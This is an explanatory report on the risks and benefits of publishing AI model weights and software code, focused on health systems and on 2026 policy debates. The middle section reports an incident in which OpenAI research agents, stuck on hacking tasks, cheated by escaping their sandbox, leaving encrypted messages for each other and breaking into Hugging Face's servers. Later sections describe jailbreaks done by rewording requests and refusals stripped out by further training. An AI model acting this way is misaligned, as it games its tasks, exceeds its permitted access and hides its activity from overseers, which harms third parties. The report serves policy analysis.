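# Publishing AI model weights and code openly: benefits, attacker advantage and the risk to health systems

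## Open weights, open code and dual use

Publishing an AI model or a computer program openly means letting anyone download, study and change it. For an AI model, the developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. For ordinary software, the developer publishes the source code, which is the text that programmers write. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI have published the weights of some of their models, and the National Health Service (NHS) in England, like many public bodies, has published code for services it builds. Supporters say that open publication makes reuse cheaper, lets outsiders check the work and reduces dependence on a single supplier. But attackers can download the same material, and concern about this has grown since AI models became good at finding security flaws. Governments, AI companies and health services disagree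 about what to publish and when.

Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, meaning that one capability serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. A hospital can use a model to find and fix a flaw in its booking system, and a criminal gang can use the same model to find and exploit it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, mentions a case from medicine in which researchers made trivial changes to a tool for making molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic.

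### Degrees of openness

A stored AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training starts with roughly random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's answers improve. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts the number of weights in the billions, and the largest models now have trillions. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, with much of the money going to training. Anyone who downloads the finished weights gets the trained model without repeating that spending.

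Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access. At the first, nobody outside the developer can use the model. At the second, people use it through an app, as with the image generator Midjourney. At the third, customers' own software sends requests to the model through a programming interface, and at the fourth, customers can also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). Models at these four levels count as closed because the developer keeps the weights. At the fifth level, users download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, and run it themselves. The last two levels add the training data and code, the sixth with restrictions on use and the seventh without.

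Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source", but most such models come without their training data or training code. A researcher who wants to check a model and has only its weights can test what it does and alter it, but cannot see what data it learned from or rebuild it from scratch.

Downloading a model also gives the user control over it. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harmful use of a model. Some safeguards are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others are run by the provider, which watches for misuse, blocks suspicious requests, bans accounts and can withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that this second kind depends on controlling access to the model, so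 a developer permanently loses these safeguards on release. The same loss of control also benefits users. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient data to the provider, and the provider cannot change or discontinue the model the hospital is using.

Not everyone who can download a model can run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) contrasts Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer recommends at least 64 specialised chips, with the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which needs 16 gigabytes of memory. A small hospital could plausibly run the gpt-oss model, but most hospitals and most petty criminals could not run Kimi K3 unless they rented the hardware.

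### Published code and published weights

Programmers keep source code in a repository, a public or private online store of a project's code and its history. Software is open source when its owners publish the source code under a licence that lets others reuse and change it. An attacker gains different things from open-source software than from open weights, though the two are easy to confuse because the terms are similar and the arguments about them overlap.

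If a health service publishes the code of its appointment-booking system, a reader can learn how the system checks passwords, how it stores names and dates of birth, and perhaps where it contains a mistake. This knowledge applies to that system and to any other that reuses the code. Someone who downloads a capable model gains a general tool, which can read the booking system's code and then the code of a pharmacy, a bank or a water company.

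Open weights and open code also add to each other's risks. The UK government's guidance *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* (2026) says that publishing code does not create weaknesses but can modestly reduce an attacker's uncertainty and speed up analysis, and that AI may increase this effect. Test results give this some support. Bengio and colleagues report that models' success at finding flaws in source code they can read does not reliably carry over to targets whose code is hidden. Hiding code therefore probably makes an attacker's work harder, but attackers can still probe a running system from outside or work backwards from the compiled program. AISI includes this second skill, called reverse engineering, in its tests of models.

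Different people also make these decisions. A health service can choose whether to publish its own code, but it has no say over whether a company in Beijing publishes weights.

Neither model weights nor code can be reliably withdrawn once published. A hosting site can delete a model's page, which puts off casual users, but copies on private disks and other sites remain. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by many companies in support of open weights, accepts that developers cannot control weights after release. The same is largely true of public code once somebody has copied the repository. As owners change their code, an old copy matches the live system less closely, although any flaw they have not fixed can still be found in it. A downloaded model, by contrast, keeps every ability it had at release, and users can train it further.

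### From flaw to harm, and from flaw to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use. To cause harm, an attacker has to find the flaw (discovery), turn it into a working method or program (an exploit), use that to get into an organisation's network and move around inside (intrusion), and then steal, encrypt or disable something (damage).

Visible code helps most with finding flaws, which is also where the evidence on AI models is strongest. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it.

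Models can write exploits as well. Mythos Preview chained together several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs on most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. Visible code also helps attackers develop exploits, because they can rehearse unobserved on their own copy of the system.

Code matters less for intrusion, because a repository does not normally contain an organisation's passwords or network layout unless somebody has left them there by mistake. Models matter a good deal. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion, with people stepping in at the critical decisions. Early in 2026 Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from end to end. That summer an autonomous agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which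 hosts open models. Commey relates that OpenAI investigated and identified the main driver as one of its own research models, which was being tested with reduced safeguards.

Attackers need less help with causing the damage itself, since simple programs can delete or encrypt files. However, one ransomware group has used a data-destroying script that a language model probably wrote.

Defenders also start by finding a flaw, then have to write a fix, distribute it, and get it installed on every affected machine. When code is public, anyone can report a flaw or propose a fix. A model speeds up both finding flaws and writing fixes, but somebody still has to check that the fix removes the flaw and breaks nothing else.

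Distributing a fix also shows where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one. The changes can be read directly in open-source software, while finding them in closed software takes reverse engineering. A capable model makes either quicker, and groups linked to states have already used AI to analyse vulnerabilities after disclosure. During the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users, attackers can use the fix to locate a flaw that many organisations still have.

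Models help least with installing patches. They can list the affected machines and test an update, but an organisation must still find the staff, schedule the downtime and accept the risk that something stops working. Commey writes that a patch protects only once defenders have validated it, rolled it out and adopted it. A tool that lets everyone find flaws ten times faster could therefore leave defenders worse off for a while, because more flaws would be known but defenders could not install the patches any faster.

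### When publication protects more than it harms

The offence–defence balance describes whether a change helps attackers or defenders more after both have adapted. Adaptation matters because the balance can shift over time. In the week a new model appears, attackers may gain more because they can act at once. A year later, software may have fewer flaws if its maintainers used the model to fix them and users installed the fixes.

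Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. If criminals can already download a model nearly as good, one more release adds little risk. A known weakness of this measure is that small additions accumulate. If ten successive releases each raised the existing risk by 5%, each might look acceptable alone, but together they would raise it by 63%.

How much an open release adds therefore depends partly on the capability lag, which is how many months open-weight models take to match the best closed models' test performance. AISI treats this lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the closed models can find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Some of AISI's measurements come from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that test whether a model can carry out a whole attack.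 One way to use this preparation time is trusted access, which means giving a capable model only to vetted users, usually defenders, before or instead of general release.

The most useful general account of when to publish predates all of these models. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. Publication informs both, so their answer depends on what each can do with the information.

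How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway, through their own discovery or from other attackers, and whether they have the skill and resources to apply it. Publication makes little difference to a first-rate intelligence agency that already knows the result, or to an amateur who cannot follow the paper. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the result but not to have reached it alone. The benefit to defenders depends on how many more people publication brings to the search for a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it spreads to everyone who needs it.

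Disclosing software flaws often does well by these standards. Attackers may find a flaw on their own, and the maintainers can usually write a fix and distribute it worldwide in an update. Computer security researchers have long disclosed flaws for this reason, and AI researchers adopted their conclusions. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that this is unsafe, because AI research can enable misuse for which no comparable fix exists. For example, if a caller uses AI to imitate a consultant's voice and get a patient's details, the hospital has no patch to install, so staff have to change how they check who is calling.

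Published weights fit the framework even less well, for two reasons. First, they widen the Goldilocks zone, because using a finished model takes far less skill than training one from a paper. Second, defenders have no single solution to distribute. To defend against a model that finds flaws in general, they have to repair each system that people might use it on.

Commey has since modelled mathematically what attackers would have had anyway. Suppose an actor who is denied a model finds an equally good substitute at a constant rate λ per year, by theft, by copying, or from a rival's release. The chance of still lacking one after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the capability is worth *q* to that actor, publication adds *q*·e^(−λt) on average at that date. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which leaves 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders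 without a substitute after one year. On those figures, if *q* is the same for both groups, withholding the model hinders defenders more than the attackers it is aimed at.

The result depends heavily on the rates, which nobody has measured. If the rate is 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds about 3.7 times as much to the attackers as to the defenders. Opportunists are a separate concern in either case, because they have almost no other route to the capability (λ close to zero), so a public release gives them nearly all of *q*.

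### The health system, and the events of 2026

"Health system" here covers hospitals and clinics, medical devices such as scanners and infusion pumps, health software such as patient records and prescribing systems, the suppliers that run laboratories or computing for hospitals, and the public health agencies that track disease and organise vaccination. The definition is broad because a flaw in one supplier's product can affect many hospitals at once. These organisations differ in how fast they can complete the repair sequence. A supplier may be able to update a web service overnight, while a hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to approve a change and then take the machine out of use to install it.

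Five events in 2026 brought the arguments about models, code and health care together:

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, a closed model, and restricts it to selected organisations that will use it for defence.
- 29 April: NHS England issues guidance, dated by HSJ, a health management journal, that makes its code repositories private by default from 11 May.
- Mid-June: the Chinese company Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes as a new worry for security researchers.
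- 24 July: Microsoft publishes the industry letter urging US policymakers not to prohibit open weights.
- 14 August: Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), delays its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

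## The case for publishing models and code

The best-known statement of the case for open weights is a letter that Microsoft published on 24 July 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it that day, when 25 companies backed it, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, signed over the weekend and that Anthropic did not. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including the open-source organisations Mozilla and the Linux Foundation.

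In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to stop the US government from banning or limiting open weights on safety grounds. The signatories start with the programmers who shared their code in the 1980s, despite the belief that software needed tight company control, and say that code from such communities now supports most of the internet. They expect open weights to do something similar for AI, because a startup or a university could build on a strong model without training one. They ask for wider access to computing power, investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no premature restrictions.

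They also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that the developer loses control of the model and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. They do not estimate how much harm open models might do, say at what level of ability a developer should hold a model back, or discuss biological misuse. The letter is therefore an argument against a general ban, and someone could accept all of it and still think a particular company should not publish a particular model.

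Nathan Lambert, who has helped build fully open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, allows in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026) that hacking may be a "red line" above which releasing weights becomes morally grey. He also calls it a blessing that open models reproduce each new ability 6 to 18 months after closed ones. But he objects to turning a specific worry about hacking into a ban on all open models, since developers in other countries would carry on and the banning country would lose its influence over them. He also doubts that many people could use a downloaded Mythos. By his rough guess, running a model of that size would take about 100 high-end chips and cost some $10,000 a day. That would stop a teenager, though probably not a well-funded ransomware gang. In October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert (2026) wrote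 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his forecast of limited harm, though he was nervous about it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that society can see criminal hacking and respond as it grows, so it does not call for the advance precautions that an AI takeover would. This argument is easier to accept for theft than for attacks on hospitals, where even the first attacks may injure patients.

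Supporters want openness for different reasons. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) lists commercial advantage, scientific progress, fear of concentrated power, and a belief in freedom that he traces to the free software movement of the 1980s. The commercial motive is clear among the signatories. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and cheap models raise demand for the other things that companies such as Microsoft and Meta sell.

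### Defenders and the Hugging Face incident

The main security argument for publishing is that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. This argument supports publishing only if attackers will get such models anyway and defenders cannot rely on closed ones.

Uren (2026) takes a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to mean that the agencies believe nobody can now confine AI's hacking abilities to benign users. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, points out that a US ban on open models would not stop a criminal from using one that China still allowed. He adds that closed services leak too, since outsiders got into Mythos while Anthropic was offering it only in a very limited private trial. In his view, only a global agreement could cap open models, and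 governments are not close to one.

Lawfare cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more companies access to Mythos. However, the best evidence about defenders is what happened to Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, where an AI agent has to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) explains that it wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it used versions that refused fewer hacking requests and left off the filters that protect its public service. The models worked on isolated machines that could reach only an internal store of software packages. Many of the 898 tasks were extremely hard, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

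Agents that were stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They used a previously unknown flaw to get through the package store to the internet, and left messages for one another in the store. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. On 9 July one agent took over a customer's application at Modal, another cloud company, and the agents used it as a base. Over the following days they combined login credentials left exposed online with previously unknown flaws in how Hugging Face processes datasets. This let them run commands on the company's servers and collect more credentials. The agents acted without human direction, and Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's count of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

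Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real alerts from noise, flagged the break-in. Staff then had to work out what the intruder had touched. They first tried leading closed models through the providers' commercial services, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models involved.

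Staff turned instead to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on their own servers. They used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials the intruder had reached, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the days they would normally have expected. None of the attack data, including the credentials it contained, left the company. Later they used GLM-5.2 and other open models to decipher most of the instructions the agents had encrypted.

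Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. The only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test, and staff found no tampering with public models. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI announced its part on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

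"Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. His business depends on open models, and the company was more cautious in its disclosure. It recommended testing a capable model and having it ready on one's own machines before an attack, but added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

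The incident shows that closed providers' safeguards can block a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that an open-weight model was good enough to do the blocked work. It also supports the signatories' claim that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, and it kept the weights from outsiders, but it still lost control of the model. One OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp the significance.

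Other facts weigh against publishing. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it deactivated the research model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. Nobody could do that with published weights. OpenAI also expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon, and anyone could then run such an agent with its safeguards removed.

A single case also leaves many questions open. Nobody knows how the investigation would have gone without GLM-5.2, or with a closed model whose provider had allowed the work. Reading logs is a different job from finding and repairing flaws, and staff closed the holes and shut the intruder out themselves. Unlike most hospitals, Hugging Face employs AI specialists and had the hardware to run a large model at short notice. Because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the attacking models' safeguards, the case gives little idea of how often customers could misuse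 OpenAI's public service in this way.

### Access for defenders without access for everyone

One objection is that Hugging Face needed permission, which a provider can give without publishing anything. Trusted access programmes exist to give it. OpenAI responded to Mythos with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which, according to Willison, it had trained to be more permissive for defensive security work. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after the attack. If it had done so a month earlier, Hugging Face staff might never have needed GLM-5.2.

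SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, rejects this as a plan for emergencies: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The advice is sensible for organisations that have not enrolled before an attack starts. But an organisation can enrol in advance, just as it would have to install and test an open model, so the need to prepare does not favour either approach.

A provider offering trusted access can vet a few hundred large companies, but a country may have thousands of clinics, laboratories and small software suppliers, many without a security team that could apply. The provider decides who qualifies, and its government may overrule it, as the White House's resistance over Mythos suggests. Investigators also still have to send sensitive logs outside their own network. Trusted access probably meets most of the needs of large, well-known defenders, and it helps attackers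 much less than open weights do. The argument for open weights is much stronger for small organisations and for those in countries that the provider's government distrusts.

### Control, cost and continuity

The other practical arguments concern ordinary users. The first is that running a model on their own machines gives them control over their data. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that customers of a hosted model must trust the provider with their data and with the answers they get back. He considers local models only somewhat safer, because a model trained by an untrustworthy developer can still behave maliciously. Running a model locally also does not remove faults in its weights.

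Open models lower costs because many companies can host the same model and compete on price, and users can give simple tasks to smaller models. Some companies have reportedly run up bills of hundreds of millions of dollars on closed models, and Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* describes companies starting to ration their use. The bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* But that saving is for one kind of work at a technology company. Mazin Gilbert, who leads the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, told Cybernews that whoever deploys a system has to secure it. A hospital without engineers to spare would have to pay for security as well as hardware.

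Continuity matters most when an organisation has built a service around one model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It disputed the government's reason, which it understood to be a narrow method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls. In the meantime, customers could only switch to another model.

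Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy in this way, but the user may still lose the right to run it. GLM-5.2 comes under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. Lambert's lecture gives examples of stricter terms. Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models allow the company to restrict use remotely, and Kimi K3's terms require hosting businesses with revenue above a threshold to sign a separate agreement. Courts have tested few such conditions. A government could also forbid public bodies to use Chinese models, and a public hospital would then have to stop using its copy even though it still worked.

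### Inspecting weights and repairing code

Supporters of open source have long argued that software becomes safer when many people can read it and propose corrections. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that many people can help with every step of repairing open code, from finding a flaw to distributing the patch, while a single company has to do all of this for closed code. Hugging Face also argues that keeping code secret offers less protection than it used to, because AI tools increasingly help with reverse engineering, even of old device software that nobody maintains.

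Willison adds that searching a program for flaws with AI costs money, and when one user pays to check an open-source library, all the others benefit. Critics of NHS England's decision use these arguments, and public bodies can also use them to justify publishing their own code. The arguments only hold if somebody fixes the flaws. If a repository has been abandoned, attackers can still read the code, but its users get no fixes.

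The signatories apply the same reasoning to models, which they say a broad community can examine, safeguard and improve. The comparison only partly holds, because weights are not source code. Rescorla notes that ordinary software is largely predictable because programmers write it as rules. But nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to a new input, even one very similar to its training examples.

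The signatories' argument that many teams can find and fix vulnerabilities is stronger for flaws in ordinary software that an open model helps to find than for flaws in the model itself. Suppose a hundred testers discover that a model recommends a dangerous dose when a question contains a spelling mistake. They can publish the finding, and somebody can train the model further on corrected examples. But no tester can identify the faulty numbers among the billions in the model, or be sure the extra training has fixed every similar case and spoiled nothing else. Other people's modified versions will keep the fault until their owners retrain or replace them.

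Outsiders can still learn a great deal from weights, because they can record a model's internal activity, repeat a test years later on exactly the same version, and try out new safeguards. With a closed service, they usually see only the answers, and the provider may change the model between tests. People disagree about whether this research makes AI safer on balance. CBS News reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it is at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop.

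Some supporters of openness think publishing weights alone is not enough. *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a 2024 post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, compared models released without their training data to old freeware, which people could run but not read. In *Public Intelligence*, a post on his blog argmin, Ben Recht welcomed the July letter but urged its signatories to support open code and training data too. A few projects, such as OLMo and Pythia, already publish all of this, but the developers of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not.

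### Who controls the technology

The last argument is that closed models concentrate power. The signatories warn that a handful of closed providers would become single points of failure and leave critical technology in few hands. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the restrictions on Mythos excessive and likely to harm security in the long run. Lambert objected in April that the world could not keep relying on one private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure.

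Open weights spread control over existing models, since any competent organisation can host, study or adapt them, but they do much less to spread the ability to make new ones. The strongest open-weight models of summer 2026 came from a few Chinese companies, and their users depend on those companies to publish the next version. Lambert wants US companies to release strong open models of their own, and Rescorla considers it critical that trusted developers offer open-weight models as well as hosted ones. Amazon has since joined in with a model called Ergo, which Lambert (2026) discussed in *Podcast #21* in December. If a developer stops publishing, users keep what they have downloaded, but defenders will be left with ageing models while attackers move on to newer ones.

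## The case for withholding some models

Few advocates of withholding want a general ban on open weights. Dario Amodei replied to the July letter three days after it appeared, in a post for Anthropic, because some people had accused the company of wanting such a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thought forbidding US companies to use them would do nothing to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He proposed mandatory pre-release safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

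Testing a model does little to settle whether to release it until someone decides which results should stop a release. One view is that developers should withhold the weights of any model above a set level of dangerous ability. Another is that they should judge each release by how much it adds to the harm attackers can already do.

### Withholding above a danger threshold

The threshold argument starts from the fact that a developer cannot recall published weights. The developer therefore has to judge correctly before release, and tests are a weak basis for that judgement. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but cannot show it is safe. In the same month, Anthropic admitted that despite extensive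 testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

The developer also can't monitor use of a model after releasing it, so it may never learn of misuse or be able to trace an attack to a user, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Companies that host open models for customers could still do some monitoring, because they know which models they are running. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, suggested that developers could arrange checks with these hosts. An attacker with enough hardware can avoid the checks by running the model without a host.

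The remaining safeguard in an openly published model is its training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks in AISI's tests, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals entirely with further training. Tse and colleagues add that only one skilled team has to do this, because it can then publish the altered model for people who couldn't alter it themselves.

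According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. The benefit depends entirely on how much defenders repair in that time.

None of this applies to a model that can do little damage, such as one that drafts discharge letters. The argument therefore needs a threshold, and so far companies have mostly set their own. OpenAI, for example, rates its models' hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, and it rated GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, "High", which is below "Critical". Tse and colleagues want lower thresholds for open weights than for closed models, because a closed model's outer safeguards reduce some of the risk. They also want developers to test both the version they plan to publish and the most dangerous version that a well-resourced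 user could make from the weights. When they wrote, no thresholds specific to open-weight models existed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, had already warned that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

Providers of closed models miss a lot of misuse, which weakens the step about monitoring. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models that he was doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Closed safeguards may have improved since. Fasano and colleagues found that similar simple tricks worked on GLM-5.3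 at least 64% of the time and failed against safeguarded Claude models, although Anthropic was testing its own product. A provider that notices misuse late can still close the account.

### Trusted access in practice

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

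In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in health care. Each had to meet security requirements first. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose organisations whose code many others depend on, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. On that basis, a supplier of patient-record software might qualify, but a single hospital would not. On 6 October Anthropic opened a broader scheme in which security teams can apply for three levels of access.

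OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has had two levels since August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the public service's filters. OpenAI recommends it for most defensive work, including investigating break-ins, a task on which closed models had failed Hugging Face a month earlier. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, for finding unknown flaws and building exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of requests for advanced attack techniques, in which the public version of Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, Sol under Daybreak Blue 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Most of the dangerous help is therefore available only through Daybreak Red. Users at both levels must prove their identity, sign legal statements and accept monitoring, and since September individual users have also needed a hardware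 security key.

Z.ai used trusted access for a much shorter time. Its model card for *GLM-5.3* says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during the last stage of training, and that the model more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploitation. Selected security partners examined GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before anyone else could use it. *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, published by KrASIA, reports that Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive functions to these partners and to verified users at first. Axios reported that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, as it had with GLM-5.2. Since then, the model has been downloaded about 410,000 times in a single month, according to its model card.

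DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for as long as they offer their most capable hacking models. Two weeks gives a developer time to test a model and strengthen its refusals, but leaves the owners of vulnerable software very little time to write, check and install fixes. Any limits on Z.ai's own service stopped mattering once attackers could download the model.

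### Judging each release by its marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a different test in February 2024. They wanted anyone who warned about an open model to show what it added to the risk from existing tools, such as web search and closed models. Their method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
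3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Work out how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The method does not justify every release. The researchers concluded that the marginal risk from automated searching for software flaws was low, because attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find flaws first, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made such images much easier to produce, people had already been harmed, and good defences were hard to find.

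Their answer on hacking depended on two stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions are much less safe now. GLM-5.3 can build a complete exploit by itself, and in August Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. A finding of low marginal risk in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about the risk of a model released in 2026.

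Kapoor and colleagues also accept that their method is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh a model's benefits against its added risk, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

Later proposals turn the idea into rules for release. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish a green-zone model in full if the risk would stay acceptable even with its safeguards removed. For a yellow-zone model, they should use staged release, access for vetted researchers, or a hosted service while they consider publishing the weights. They should suspend release of a red-zone model. Testing requirements rise from simple checks for models well below the best closed models to the most intensive testing and an outside audit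 for models that exceed them.

American laboratories want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, proposes offering this exemption as an incentive. A laboratory that used the exemption would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

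These approaches differ over who has to prove what. Özcan and colleagues would allow open release only with credible evidence that developers can control the risks, so a lack of evidence counts against publishing. If Krueger is right that no test can show a model is safe, a strict version of this rule would block almost any powerful model. Under the method of Kapoor and colleagues, somebody has to show that the model adds risk, so a lack of evidence tends to favour publishing, and a dangerous model could be released because nobody had studied it.

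### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 criminal groups can attack a country's hospitals. Each makes 20 attempts a year and 10% of attempts succeed, which gives 100 × 20 × 0.10 = 200 successful attacks a year. A developer is considering whether to publish two models. Model A does what a freely downloadable model already does, slightly faster. Model B is better than any model attackers can get now, and publishing it would let 50 less skilled groups attack hospitals too.

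| Situation | Groups | Success rate | Successful attacks a year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 100 | 10% | 200 | |
| Model A, first year | 100 | 10.2% | 204 | +4 |
| Model A, after defenders adapt | 100 | 9.8% | 196 | −4 |
| Model B, first year | 150 | 16% | 480 | +280 |
| Model B, after defenders adapt | 150 | 12% | 360 | +160 |

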